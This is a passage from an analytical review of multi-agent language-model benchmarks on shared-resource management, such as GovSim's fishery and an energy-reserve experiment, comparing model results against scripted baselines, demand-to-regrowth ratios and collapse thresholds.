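Claude-3 Haiku had emptied the lake in the first month of every run, but with the extra line it sustained the fishery in all five runs and caught 109 tons per agent. Llama-3-70B went from no surviving runs to five out of five in both the fishery and the pollution scenario. GPT-4-turbo's fishing groups caught exactly 10 tons per agent every month. (The tables label this row GPT-4, but its baseline figures are those of GPT-4-turbo.) However, Llama-3-70B still stripped the pasture in the first month of every run, and Llama-2-13B didn't improve in any scenario.

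If these models had been maximizing their take regardless of the consequences, a line of information should have made little difference. For many of them, the problem seems to have been that they did not work out the limit or did not try to find it.

But the line contains both a moral idea and a number. *Reproducibility Study* tried to separate the two and found that most of the improvement came from the number. Prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. This makes it less likely that the original prompt improved the agents' moral reasoning, but it doesn't show whether they understood the limit or just copied it. Giving them a wrong number, such as 15 tons each on a full lake, would help test this. Agents that understood the doubling rule could reject the number. If they all copied it, they would empty the lake in the second month.

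*Theory of Scene* looks more closely at how agents come to overharvest. It compares seven reasoning formats, which are instructions on what to consider before acting, using the same language model for each. Under ReAct, a common format in which a model reasons about the situation and then picks an action, agents tended to ask for half the pool. That would be correct for a single harvester, because the remaining half doubles and refills the pool, but five agents doing this ask for two and a half times what the pool contains.

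Other formats had each agent predict what the others would do. Those agents often expected the others to harvest heavily and tried to get their share first. This looks more like a lack of restraint, although an agent that really faced four greedy agents would gain little by holding back. So, depending on its instructions, the same model can collapse the same resource by miscalculating or by trying to harvest before the others do.

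The two explanations lead to different predictions when the sustainable limit is harder to calculate. GovSim's limit is unusually easy, since agents only have to halve the stock. With a growth multiplier of 1.5, the limit is a third of the stock, or 6 whole tons each from a full lake. With logistic growth, a full lake adds no fish, so the limit at full stock is zero. Agents would have to fish the stock down before they could take the maximum sustainable yield every month. If models fail because they do not work out the limit, they should do worse as the calculation gets harder, and giving them the right number in the prompt should help.

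If models fail because they lack restraint, telling them the sustainable share should help much less. Results would depend on how that share compares with what an agent can get by helping to empty the lake. In GovSim, an agent can take 10 tons every month or 20 tons once. With a regrowth multiplier of 1.1, the sustainable share falls below 2 tons a month, but the one-time catch is still 20 tons.

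### Which models sustain the resource now

The 2024 models are well behind current ones, and later work has changed some of the conclusions. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced the original results, including the advantage of larger models. It also tested Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled variant of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on the larger one's output. Models trained to reason at length did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Explicit limits in the prompt helped older models a great deal, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

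*Reproducibility Study* challenged the claim that only the largest models succeed. It found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached a sustainable equilibrium. In 2024, no open model smaller than Qwen-110B survived a single run without the universalization line.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* includes a version of the game where all agents have equal power, and survival rates in that version now barely distinguish between models. In the main table, which covers six models with five runs each, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and o3 survived every run, while o4-mini survived two.

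Better models are only part of the reason. GPT-4o also took part in the original benchmark, where it survived 53.3 per cent of its runs. The newer game is easier in one important way, because agents also earn points for what they leave in the pool. For every 3 dollars an agent takes, it earns 1 point but loses 0.75 points from its quarter share of the remainder. Its immediate gain is only 0.25 points, whereas a fisherman in GovSim keeps the full value of each ton. A group that never takes anything earns 1,440 points over twelve rounds, the highest possible total, while agents who never fish in GovSim earn nothing. Taking the sustainable maximum of 60 dollars every round would earn the group 960 points.

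Groups with a perfect survival rate can also empty the pool in the final round. The Llama-3.3-70B groups earned 920 points in every run, which is what four agents would earn by taking 15 dollars each for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth.

Models with equal survival rates in the easier game behaved differently once one agent had more power. In one version, three agents harvest first, and a fourth, the king, may then take any amount of what is left. GPT-4o still survived every run and o3 survived two out of five, but the other four models, including GPT-5, survived none. GPT-4o-mini lasted a single round.

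*Theory of Scene* shows that even GovSim's standard resource is not yet easy for every recent model. It tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in 2026, with extended reasoning switched off. The agents played 50 games in each scenario, without discussion or the universalization line. The paper defines "survival" as the share of the twelve rounds that a group lasted, so its percentages are not comparable with GovSim's survival rates. With the ReAct format, groups lasted 26.5 per cent of the game, or about three rounds. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged about six rounds across the three scenarios, also without discussion but with a different agent design.

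Changing only the reasoning format raised the result from 16.4 to 85.2 per cent. The best format contains an instruction to work out whether the agents are sharing a resource and, if so, to divide it among themselves. It does not include the sustainable number. The format was tested in the same paper that introduced it, so an independent replication would be useful.

Even these agents occasionally made mistakes that ended the run. In longer games of up to 120 rounds, they normally divided half the pool among themselves, but sometimes divided all of it. Half of the pasture runs had ended by round 12 and half of the pollution runs by round 28. If the risk of a run ending was the same in every round, it was about 5.6 per cent per round in the pasture scenario and 2.4 per cent in the pollution scenario. A pasture group can make the right decision in about 94 per cent of rounds and still have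 only an even chance of lasting 12 rounds.

Prompt wording unrelated to the resource also affects results. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) added statements to GovSim's prompts about how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. It tested four models in groups of three and compared entirely positive relations with entirely negative ones. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and relation type, the positive version scored clearly higher on a sustainability index. Compared with a prompt that did not mention relations, the effect depended on the model. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 stayed close to its original score, while Llama-3.3-70B improved substantially in several set-ups.

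All of these results support the claim that outcomes depend on the agents, but an agent in these experiments is a model together with its instructions, its memory and its opportunities to talk. A score for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in one reasoning format is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would score in another.

Whether the benchmark still separates models depends on the score used and how the agents are set up. When capable models have equal power, they may all survive every run, but their gain and efficiency can still differ. In the 2024 fishery, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both survived every run, with efficiencies of 91 and 59 per cent respectively. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

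### Would the ranking hold in another lake?

Giving every model the same resource allows a fair comparison at that setting, but does not show that they would rank in the same order at a different one. Two scripted groups show how the order can reverse. The agents in group A always take 10 tons each. Those in group B read the growth rate, calculate the maximum sustainable yield and take 10 per cent more than that every month.

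At GovSim's multiplier of 2, group A lasts the full year, and group B empties the lake in the fourth month. At a multiplier of 1.1, group A's first catch leaves 50 tons, which grow to 55. Its second leaves 5 tons, which grow to 5.5, and the group empties the lake in the third month. Group B, with the same relative excess as before, now lasts the full year. A benchmark would rank A first at a multiplier of 2 and B first at 1.1.

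The reversal is plausible for language models because the 2024 results include one. GPT-4-turbo beat Claude-3 Opus in the fishery but lost to it in the pasture, although the arithmetic was the same. If changing the story can change which model does better, changing the growth rate might too.

Piatti and colleagues list varying regrowth rates among the possible extensions of GovSim and note that its modular design makes the resource easy to change. *Theory of Scene* and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* both kept the doubling rule, so their results don't show whether models calculate the limit or have merely settled on 10 tons. A useful test would run the same models at several growth rates and state the rate in the prompt each time. Only models that calculate the limit would then change their catch.

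## Does depletion begin where demand passes regrowth?

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this. They gave groups of language models a shared energy reserve that regrew at one of four rates, and kept the agents' demand, the prompt and the group size the same. The groups kept the reserve in good condition at the two faster rates but ran it down at the two slower ones, where demand exceeded the reserve's maximum regrowth.

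Interpreting this result requires comparing the models with agents that have no judgement and draw on the same reserve. The paper doesn't include such a baseline, but its published rules are detailed enough to calculate one.

### The shared reserve

The four agents are prosumers, electricity users who also produce some of their own. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, of which 3 kWh can be switched off. Each owns a 10 kWh battery. The shared reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full.

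During the day, each agent divides its surplus between its own battery and the shared reserve, which keeps 95 per cent of any contribution. The reserve also regrows by the logistic rule, fastest when half full and not at all when full or empty.

At night, an agent first decides how much flexible demand to switch off ("curtailment"). Its battery covers as much of the remaining demand as it can, and the agent may request the rest from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve contains, the simulation reduces them all by the same proportion. The public grid supplies any remaining shortfall as expensive "fallback energy".

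If all four agents store their whole surplus and switch nothing off, each is 2.75 kWh short every night after the first, or 11 kWh for the group. On the first night they need only 1 kWh in total from the reserve, because each battery starts with 2.5 kWh.

Every kilowatt-hour that passes through the reserve also lowers its capacity slightly, and ending a night below 30 per cent of capacity lowers it further. Some of the lost capacity returns when use is light.

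### Four ratios of demand to regrowth

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues divided the group's nightly demand of 11 kWh by the reserve's maximum sustainable yield, rK/4, where r is the regrowth rate and K the capacity. They chose regrowth rates to make this ratio 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

| Demand-to-yield ratio | Regrowth rate r | Maximum sustainable yield (kWh per round) | Demand (kWh per round) |
|---|---|---|---|
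| 0.8 | 0.917 | 13.75 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 11.00 | 11 |
| 1.1 | 0.667 | 10.00 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 0.611 | 9.17 | 11 |

Each group consisted of four copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds at each ratio. The agents could not communicate or see one another's choices, and they did not know how long a run would last. In each round they saw their own battery and demand, the reserve's level and capacity, and that day's expected regrowth, but they had no record of earlier rounds.

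Each agent's assigned goal was to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or to cooperate.

The prompt's description of regrowth, "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", could have misled the agents. It is correct when the reserve is at least half full, but below half, regrowth shrinks as the reserve empties. An agent that relied on this description would expect a depleted reserve to refill quickly. The figure for the current day's regrowth was accurate, but without a record of earlier rounds, an agent could not see that regrowth was falling.

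The agents had enough information to follow a simple sustainable rule. At a ratio of 1.2, the opening message gave an expected regrowth of 9.17 kWh, and the prompt stated that four prosumers with the same role shared the reserve. If each agent requested no more than a quarter of the regrowth and switched off some flexible demand to cover the shortfall, the reserve would never shrink. *Theory of Scene* includes a GovSim example in which five agents did the equivalent without discussion, each asking for its 10-ton share of what the lake could regrow. Unlike the energy agents, those agents had instructions to work out whether they were sharing a resource.

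### Results for the three models

The main score is the reserve gap, which measures how far and for how long the reserve stays below half its capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest:

gap = (1/T) · Σ max(0, (Mₜ − xₜ)/Mₜ)

T is the number of rounds, xₜ is the energy left at the end of night t, and Mₜ is half the capacity in that round. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half capacity, and 1 if it is empty throughout. Unlike GovSim's survival time, the gap distinguishes a nearly empty resource from a healthy one, but it does not distinguish between levels above half.

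The table lists mean gaps over ten runs. The last two columns show further checks at a ratio of 1.2. The first has faster regrowth and higher demand, and the second has the models set to reason for longer.

| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | 1.2, faster regrowth | 1.2, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 | 0.463 |
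| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 | 0.581 |

For every model, all ten runs at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than any run at 1.0. An exact permutation test, which counts how many ways of shuffling the 20 runs between the two ratios would separate them as strongly, gives p ≈ 0.000005 for each model, the lowest value possible with two groups of ten.

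Depletion was slow. At a ratio of 1.2, the average reserve fell below half its capacity between rounds 5 and 7, depending on the model. In 29 of the 30 runs, it fell to 0.5 kWh or less, on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. Rounds 13 to 24 accounted for more than 93 per cent of each model's fallback energy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the behaviour self-defeating because the same agents that drained the reserve later had to do without it.

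### What agents would do without thinking

At what ratio would four scripted agents run the reserve down if each stored its whole surplus every day, never contributed to the reserve, never switched anything off and requested all of its remaining demand every night?

Leave wear aside for now. The reserve holds steady at a level x if one day's regrowth replaces one night's demand D:

r·x·(1 − x/K) = D

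If ρ is the demand-to-yield ratio, D equals ρ·rK/4, and solving for x gives

x = (K/2) · (1 ± √(1 − ρ))

At a ratio of 0.8, the two solutions are about 43.4 and 16.6 kWh. Between them, regrowth exceeds demand and the reserve rises. Above 43.4 kWh, the reserve falls, so one that starts at 30 kWh settles at about 43 kWh. At a ratio of 1.0, both solutions are 30 kWh. Above 1.0, the expression under the root is negative, so no reserve level can sustain full demand every night, and the script eventually empties the reserve.

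A demand-to-yield ratio of 1 is therefore where depletion should begin if the agents pay no attention to the reserve. The result at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0 is weak evidence of good management because the script would also have had a gap of zero. In GovSim a greedy agent can ask for the whole lake, but here no agent can draw more than it still needs that night. This limit may be why favourable conditions were enough for the models in this experiment, although Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found they were not enough for groups of people.

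The very low p-values have the same limitation. They show that the reserve does worse when regrowth is slower, as it would under the script.

The depth of the gap is more informative. At a ratio of 1.1, the calculation for the script runs as follows:

1. In round 1, the reserve grows from 30 to 40 kWh. The charged batteries cover most of the first night's demand, so the agents draw 1 kWh and leave 39.
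2. In round 2, the reserve grows by 9.1 kWh and the agents draw 11, which leaves 37.1. From then on, the draw exceeds regrowth in every round.
3. The reserve ends a night below 30 kWh for the first time in round 8, with 29.9 left. It is down to 6.6 kWh after round 20 and empty after round 21.
4. The nightly shortfalls below 30 kWh add up to 111.2 kWh for rounds 8 to 20 and 120 kWh for the four empty rounds. Dividing the total of 231.2 by 24 × 30 gives a gap of 0.32.

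At a ratio of 1.2, the script's reserve falls below 30 kWh in round 5 and runs out in round 15. The shortfalls total 414.9 kWh, which gives a gap of 0.58. Adding the paper's wear rules makes the reserve run out one round earlier at each ratio and changes the gaps to 0.356 and 0.582.

Grok's gaps were 0.355 and 0.576, so its groups treated the reserve almost exactly as the script would. In the ten runs at a ratio of 1.1, the standard deviation of Grok's gap was only 0.001. At a ratio of 1.2, its average request over the first twelve rounds was 1.11 times the maximum sustainable yield, the same as the script's.

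GPT and Gemini did hold back somewhat. At a ratio of 1.1, GPT's gap was a little over a third of the script's and Gemini's was about two thirds. At 1.2, their gaps were roughly 68 and 78 per cent of the script's. These differences are between three and six standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the restraint mostly delayed depletion rather than preventing it.

The size of the requests is a poor guide to restraint. Gemini's early requests averaged 13.6 kWh per round, or 1.48 times the maximum sustainable yield. This was more than the script's requests, yet Gemini's gap was smaller, probably because its agents put part of their surplus into the reserve instead of their batteries and then had to request more at night. Each kilowatt-hour deposited and later requested back adds 1 kWh to the requests but removes only 0.05 kWh from the reserve, so gross requests overstate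 the drain.

Even Grok differed from the script once the reserve was empty. The group is then 11 kWh short every night, and in a run at a ratio of 1.2 the script would use about 112 kWh of fallback energy, while Grok used 28 kWh. The agents had no other source of energy, so they must have avoided most of the difference by switching off flexible demand. This came too late to help the reserve, which cannot regrow from zero unless an agent contributes to it.

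Recovery was still possible at that point. An agent that switches off all its flexible demand needs 7 kWh at night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh, so it can contribute 0.25 kWh a day. If all four agents did so at a ratio of 1.2, the reserve would return to about half its capacity in seven rounds. None of the models restored the reserve within a run.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar …* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) also used a baseline without reasoning, but for a simpler kind of shared supply. In every round, agents decided whether to request one unit from a system with a fixed capacity. The language-model agents often did worse than they would have by flipping coins, whereas no model in the energy experiment did clearly worse than the script.

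### Faster regrowth and more reasoning

The depletion might have had more to do with slow regrowth than with high demand, because a resource that regrows slowly leaves little room to recover from a mistake. To check this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised the regrowth rate to 0.90, close to the rate in the abundant condition, and increased the group's demand from 11 to 16.2 kWh. The maximum sustainable yield rose to 13.5 kWh, so the ratio of demand to maximum sustainable yield stayed at 1.2.

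All three models depleted the reserve, with larger gaps than under slow regrowth. This supports the paper's conclusion that slow recovery is not the cause. The ratio was the same, but demand now exceeded the maximum sustainable yield by 2.7 kWh per round instead of 1.8, and the reserve was no bigger. The script would therefore empty it in round 10 instead of 14, for a gap of about 0.72. Grok's gap was 0.717, and GPT's and Gemini's were both 0.630, so the larger gaps are not a sign that the models became greedier.

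In the other check, the models were set to reason for longer. Gemini's gap at a ratio of 1.2 fell from 0.455 to 0.102, far more than chance would explain. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but both changes were small enough to be chance.

Gemini's result is the best evidence in the experiment that the agents affect the outcome. Its groups did better at a ratio of 1.2 with more reasoning than at 1.1 with less, so a change in the agents outweighed a change in the resource. Even with more reasoning, Gemini's average reserve still fell below half its capacity. The paper concludes that extra reasoning helps some models and not others, and one check at one ratio can't support a broader claim.

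### Could the groups have avoided it?

At a ratio of 1.2, the group needs to draw about 1.8 kWh less per night to stay within the maximum sustainable yield. That is 0.46 kWh per agent, out of 3 kWh of flexible demand. At a ratio of 1.1, a cut of 0.25 kWh per agent is enough. Wear raises both figures slightly, but the required cut is still a small part of each agent's flexible demand.

The paper makes the point more formally with two computed benchmarks. Both measure an agent's service in a round as

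u = −(f + c/2)

where f is its fallback energy and c the demand it switched off, so a kilowatt-hour of fallback costs twice as much as one of curtailment. Both add up this service over an endless series of rounds, with each round counting γ times as much as the one before. At a discount factor γ of 0.95, service ten rounds from now has a weight of about 0.60. At 0.90 its weight is only about 0.35.

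In the first benchmark, a social planner picks one policy for all four agents to maximise their combined service. The policy fixes three fractions: how much surplus to contribute, how much flexible demand to switch off and how much of the remaining demand to request. With γ at 0.95, the planner's gap is zero at all four main ratios, so at each of them some policy would have preserved the reserve.

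In the second benchmark, called open access, each agent maximises only its own service and ignores the harm it does to the others. A computer search looks for policies that no single agent would gain much by changing. The table gives the resulting gaps alongside the script's gaps, which follow from the paper's rules, including wear. All of these gaps are zero at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0.

| Condition | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.91 | γ = 0.92 | γ = 0.93 | γ = 0.94 and above | Full-demand script |
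|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.356 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.582 |
| Ratio 1.2, faster regrowth | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.72 |

Agents who cared only about their own supply would still have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds, so self-interest alone did not make depletion inevitable.

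The paper acknowledges that these benchmarks have limits. The policies are constant, so a computed agent cannot ease off as the reserve shrinks or take advantage of others who do. The search accepts a policy if an agent could improve its result by no more than about 5 per cent, and it may miss better alternatives. The calculations also assume that play never ends, whereas the models' runs stopped after 24 rounds. At γ = 0.95, rounds after the 24th make up about 29 per cent of the total weight. But the models did not know when the run would end, so they had no reason to use up the reserve in the final rounds.

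### Impatience or inattention

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like "impatient optimisers". In both slow-regrowth scarcity conditions, GPT's gap lies between the open-access results for discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's lies between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's is close to the result for 0.90. The researchers describe only what happened to the reserve and do not claim that the models discount the future internally. They mention limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and failure to coordinate as other possible causes.

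At ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, the comparison cannot show whether a model is impatient or does not plan at all. The open-access gaps at γ = 0.90 match the script's to three decimal places, and at a ratio of 1.2 both the γ = 0.90 agent and the script empty the reserve in round 14. This is probably because the best policy for such an impatient agent is to request its full demand every night.

Faster regrowth distinguishes the optimiser from the script. Restraint brings benefits sooner when a resource recovers quickly, so an optimiser with a discount factor of 0.90 preserves more of the reserve and its gap falls from 0.582 to 0.193. The script's gap rises, as did the gaps of all the models. To explain GPT's gap of 0.630, its discount factor would have to be below 0.90 in this condition, although it was above 0.91 in the other two. The same script matches Grok's gap in all three scarcity conditions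 without any such adjustment.

The simpler description of Grok's agents is that they requested what they needed until the reserve ran out. GPT and Gemini were more cautious, but their results under faster regrowth do not fit an optimiser with a fixed degree of impatience either. They may have reacted to a low reserve or to the prompt's warning about heavy use. The averages in the paper are not enough to choose between these explanations, but the agents' choices in each round might be. Agents reacting to the reserve should have requested less as it shrank, while agents following a fixed habit should have requested about the same amount until it was empty.

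### The ratio as a measure of difficulty

The demand-to-yield ratio measures how difficult a resource is. Danassis and colleagues use multiples of the sustainable harvesting limit in much the same way for trained agents. The energy reserve resembles the forest in the foraging problem when the ratio is at most 1, and the pasture when it is higher.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adapts GovSim's fishery so that each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round, or 35 in total. In its standard environment, the lake can supply 50 units, so the ratio of demand to supply is 0.7. In the other two environments, the lake's capacity shrinks during the run until it can supply only 32.5 or 28 units, which raises the ratio to about 1.08 or 1.25.

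But commons with similar ratios can pose very different problems. In the fishery, an agent that cannot cover its 7 units from its catch and savings drops out permanently, so at a ratio of 1.25 the lake cannot feed everyone for long. In the energy experiment, an agent at a ratio of 1.2 has to give up less than half a kilowatt-hour a night. It could even manage without the reserve, because its daytime surplus covers all the demand it cannot switch off. These agents could therefore save the reserve at any ratio. A ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the demand is essential.

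The original GovSim has no fixed ratio of demand to regrowth. Its agents pursue income, and the rules don't set an amount they need, so the ratio depends on how much they choose to harvest, even when the lake and prompt are the same.

The ratio also doesn't account for the size of the reserve relative to demand, which is why the script did worse with faster regrowth at the same ratio of 1.2. The length of the run also matters. At a ratio of 1.0, the script loses about 1.5 kWh of capacity to wear over 24 rounds. This lowers the maximum sustainable yield from 11 to about 10.7 kWh, so demand exceeds regrowth even at the nominal break-even point. The script's reserve would fall below half its capacity in round 26, two rounds after the experiment ended.

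### Tests that would settle more

All three models start to fail between ratios of 1.0 and 1.1, close to the script's break-even point, but the experiment's four ratios are too few to locate each model's threshold more precisely. A model that planned ahead would preserve the reserve at ratios above 1, and the highest such ratio would measure its restraint. At a ratio of 2, for example, the group would have to halve its draw, which it could do by switching off 5.5 of its 12 kWh of flexible demand.

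Different starting levels would help to distinguish management from luck. At a ratio of 0.8, the script is safe when the reserve starts at 30 kWh, but would empty it in round 7 if it started at 9 kWh. Agents who cut back for a few rounds could let the reserve recover, so abundant regrowth would no longer guarantee a perfect score. At a ratio of 1.2, starting with a full reserve of 60 kWh would reduce the script's gap from 0.58 to 0.43 without any change in behaviour (ignoring wear). Battery charge has a similar effect: if the agents' batteries had started empty, the script's gap at a ratio of 1.1 would have been 0.65 instead of 0.32. A gap therefore means little unless the baseline starts with the same reserve and battery charge.

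The experiment also does not show what stronger models would do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* presents GPT-5.4 mini as a small, fast model, and it scored below the full GPT-5.4 on every listed test of coding and tool use. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes that model as the fastest and most cost-efficient of its series. Still, a stronger model might not be more careful by default. Grok 4.3 had the largest gaps of the three models tested, although it ranked just above Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch on Artificial Analysis's general capability index (2026).

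New runs could also give the agents the full regrowth rule and a record of earlier rounds. If Grok then preserved the reserve at a ratio of 1.2, missing information would be the most likely cause of its original result. That explanation would be much less likely if Grok still requested its full demand until the reserve was empty.

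## Do regrowth shape and collapse points change behaviour or only the arithmetic?

A collapse threshold can change a benchmark result by determining which harvest paths end the run, and it may also make agents more careful if they know about it. Only the second effect is evidence about the agents. The GovSim prompt leaves out the 5-ton threshold, so agents have no reason to avoid it.

### Cut-offs and tipping points

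GovSim's collapse threshold ends the run but doesn't change how the fish breed. Without it, even 4 tons of fish would keep doubling until the lake was full.

Some real populations do fail at low numbers. When few animals remain, they may struggle to find mates or lose the protection of a group, which biologists call the Allee effect. If the effect is so strong that the population shrinks below a certain level even when nobody harvests it, economists speak of critical depensation. That level is a tipping point. A common way to model it is to add one factor to the logistic rule:

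next stock = x + r·x·(1 − x/K)·(x/A − 1)

Here x is the stock left after the harvest and A is the tipping point. The last factor is negative when x is below A, so the stock shrinks. A stock of exactly A is at an unstable equilibrium. With K = 100, A = 20 and r = 0.5, a stock of 21 tons gains about 0.4 tons in a month, and a stock of 19 tons loses about 0.4.

A fixed quota creates a similar tipping point under ordinary logistic growth. In the energy experiment, at a demand-to-yield ratio of 0.8, drawing the full demand every night drains the reserve if it starts below about 16.6 kWh. But that point disappears as soon as the agents stop drawing energy, whereas a fish stock below a biological tipping point keeps declining even after fishing stops.

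Regrowth can also need a higher stock to recover than the level at which it slowed, which is known as hysteresis. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) analyses a resource with two tipping points. If the stock falls below the lower one, reproduction switches to a slow rate and stays there until the stock reaches the higher one.

### The same catches in three lakes

Suppose a group takes 50 tons, GovSim's maximum sustainable yield, in each of the first two months and then stops fishing. The table shows the stock at the start of selected months in three lakes, each with a capacity of 100 tons. The first is GovSim's, the second has logistic growth with r = 1, and the third has the tipping point described above. The maximum sustainable yields of the second and third lakes are about 25 and 26 tons a month.

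| Month | Doubling | Logistic | Tipping point at 20 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 68.8 |
| 3 | 100 | 43.8 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 68.4 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 100 | 99.0 | 15.6 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |

In the first lake, the group has not overfished. In the second, it has taken twice what the lake can sustain, but the stock recovers within four months of the closure. In the third, the second catch leaves 18.75 tons, just below the tipping point, and the fish die out even though the group never fishes again.

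If the group had taken 48 tons in the second month instead of 50, it would have left 20.75 tons, and the third lake would have held about 57 tons at the start of month 12. Those 2 tons determine whether this lake survives, though they would have made no difference in GovSim's lake.

The third lake's collapse becomes inevitable in month 2, but a benchmark with a 5-ton cut-off would record eleven months of survival. A ten-month run would count as a complete success. The mistake can therefore go undetected for a long time if the benchmark only scores survival. A better measure for a lake like this would be whether the stock left after each harvest stayed above the tipping point.

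### Where designers put the cut-off

The cut-offs in use differ in size and in when they apply. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) adapts GovSim's fishery to logistic growth and sets its own cut-off. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* keeps GovSim's doubling but has no cut-off above zero in its growth rule.

| Benchmark | Cut-off | Share of full stock | Stock it applies to |
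|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim, *Theory of Scene* | 5 of 100 units | 5% | start of the round |
| *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* | $12 of $120 | 10% | after harvest, before regrowth |
| Ye and Steinhardt | 100 of 3,000 fish | 3.3% | after harvest, before regrowth |
| Danassis and colleagues | 0.0001 | about 0.002% with eight agents at the limit of sustainable harvesting | current stock |
| *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | 0 of 100 units | 0% | after harvest |

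Agents can only take multiples of 3 dollars, so the cut-off is 12 dollars, the least that gives each of the four agents something. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* treats a smaller remainder as depleted because the agents could no longer divide it meaningfully. Yet a remainder of 9 dollars would double to 18 by the next round, which would again be enough for all four agents.

This rule is stricter than it looks because the pool doubles after the check. A remainder of 12 dollars corresponds to 24 dollars at the start of the next round, or 20 per cent of capacity. GovSim's equivalent is 5 per cent.

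GovSim's own cut-off of 5 tons rarely decides a run. The simulation counts in whole tons, so the cut-off only matters when a group leaves 1 or 2 tons at the end of a month. If the group leaves nothing, the lake is lost anyway, and if it leaves 3 tons, the stock is above the cut-off again by the next month.

Moving the cut-off usually changes little when quotas are fixed. Agents who take 60 tons a month from GovSim's lake empty it in the third month under every rule in the table, because the stock drops past all the cut-offs at once.

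The choice of collapse rule matters when the stock stays low. Suppose a group takes 60 per cent of the fish in a lake each month, and the remaining stock then doubles. The stock shrinks by a fifth each month, leaving about 8.6 tons at the start of month 12. Under GovSim's rule, the group survives the year. A 10 per cent cut-off applied after the harvest ends the run in month 8, when only 8.4 tons remain. With a cut-off at zero, the group could continue indefinitely if fish were divisible.

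The same difference would change some of the 2024 results. Claude-3 Sonnet's fishing groups survived for two months but left only about 8 tons after the first harvest, so the stricter rule would have ended their runs at that point.

The collapse cut-off of 0.0001 hardly matters in the fishery of Danassis and colleagues. If nobody fishes and r = 1, a stock just above it grows about 2.7-fold per step, so it would return to near its usual level in little more than a dozen of the 500 steps. GovSim's 5 per cent cut-off would change which runs count as collapses only in a narrow band just above the limit of sustainable harvesting. When the unharvested stock is 1 per cent above that limit, maximum effort holds the fishery at about 4.5 per cent of its unharvested level indefinitely. This would count as a collapse under a 5 per cent cut-off, but the limit itself would rise by only about 1 per cent.

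How a benchmark treats the last round can matter more than the value of the collapse threshold. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* defines survival time as the number of rounds that leave at least 12 dollars in the pool. Under that definition, a group that empties the pool in round 12 survives eleven rounds and fails. But the paper reports twelve rounds and a perfect survival rate for the Llama-3.3-70B groups, whose earnings suggest that they did this. The benchmark apparently did not apply the threshold when scoring the final round.

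### Collapse by chance

All these thresholds are fixed. Economists often use a hazard model instead, in which a resource can collapse at any stock level and the probability of collapse stays the same or falls as the stock grows. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* points out that if this probability is constant and above zero, the resource eventually collapses, even if the stock never changes.

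A random risk of collapse would weaken the link between survival and management in a benchmark. If the risk were 1 per cent per round, about 11 per cent of perfectly managed groups would fail within 12 rounds and about 70 per cent within 120. A fixed tipping point is fairer to the agents because a group that stays above it is safe.

Random fluctuations can still push a stock across a fixed point. *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which individuals switch between restrained and heavy harvesting, while single units of the resource appear and disappear at random. These chance events keep the stock swinging up and down in a finite system, whereas it would settle down in an infinitely large one. Relative to the resource's capacity, the random forces on it shrink as the square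 root of capacity grows, so they are about three times as strong with 100 units as with 1,000.

The study examines these cycles, not how often they wipe out a resource, and its mathematics works best for large systems. It is a reason to be careful about adding random regrowth to a lake of 100 tons with five agents. In GovSim's standard version, regrowth is not random, so chance enters mainly through the agents' choices.

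### What people do near a tipping point

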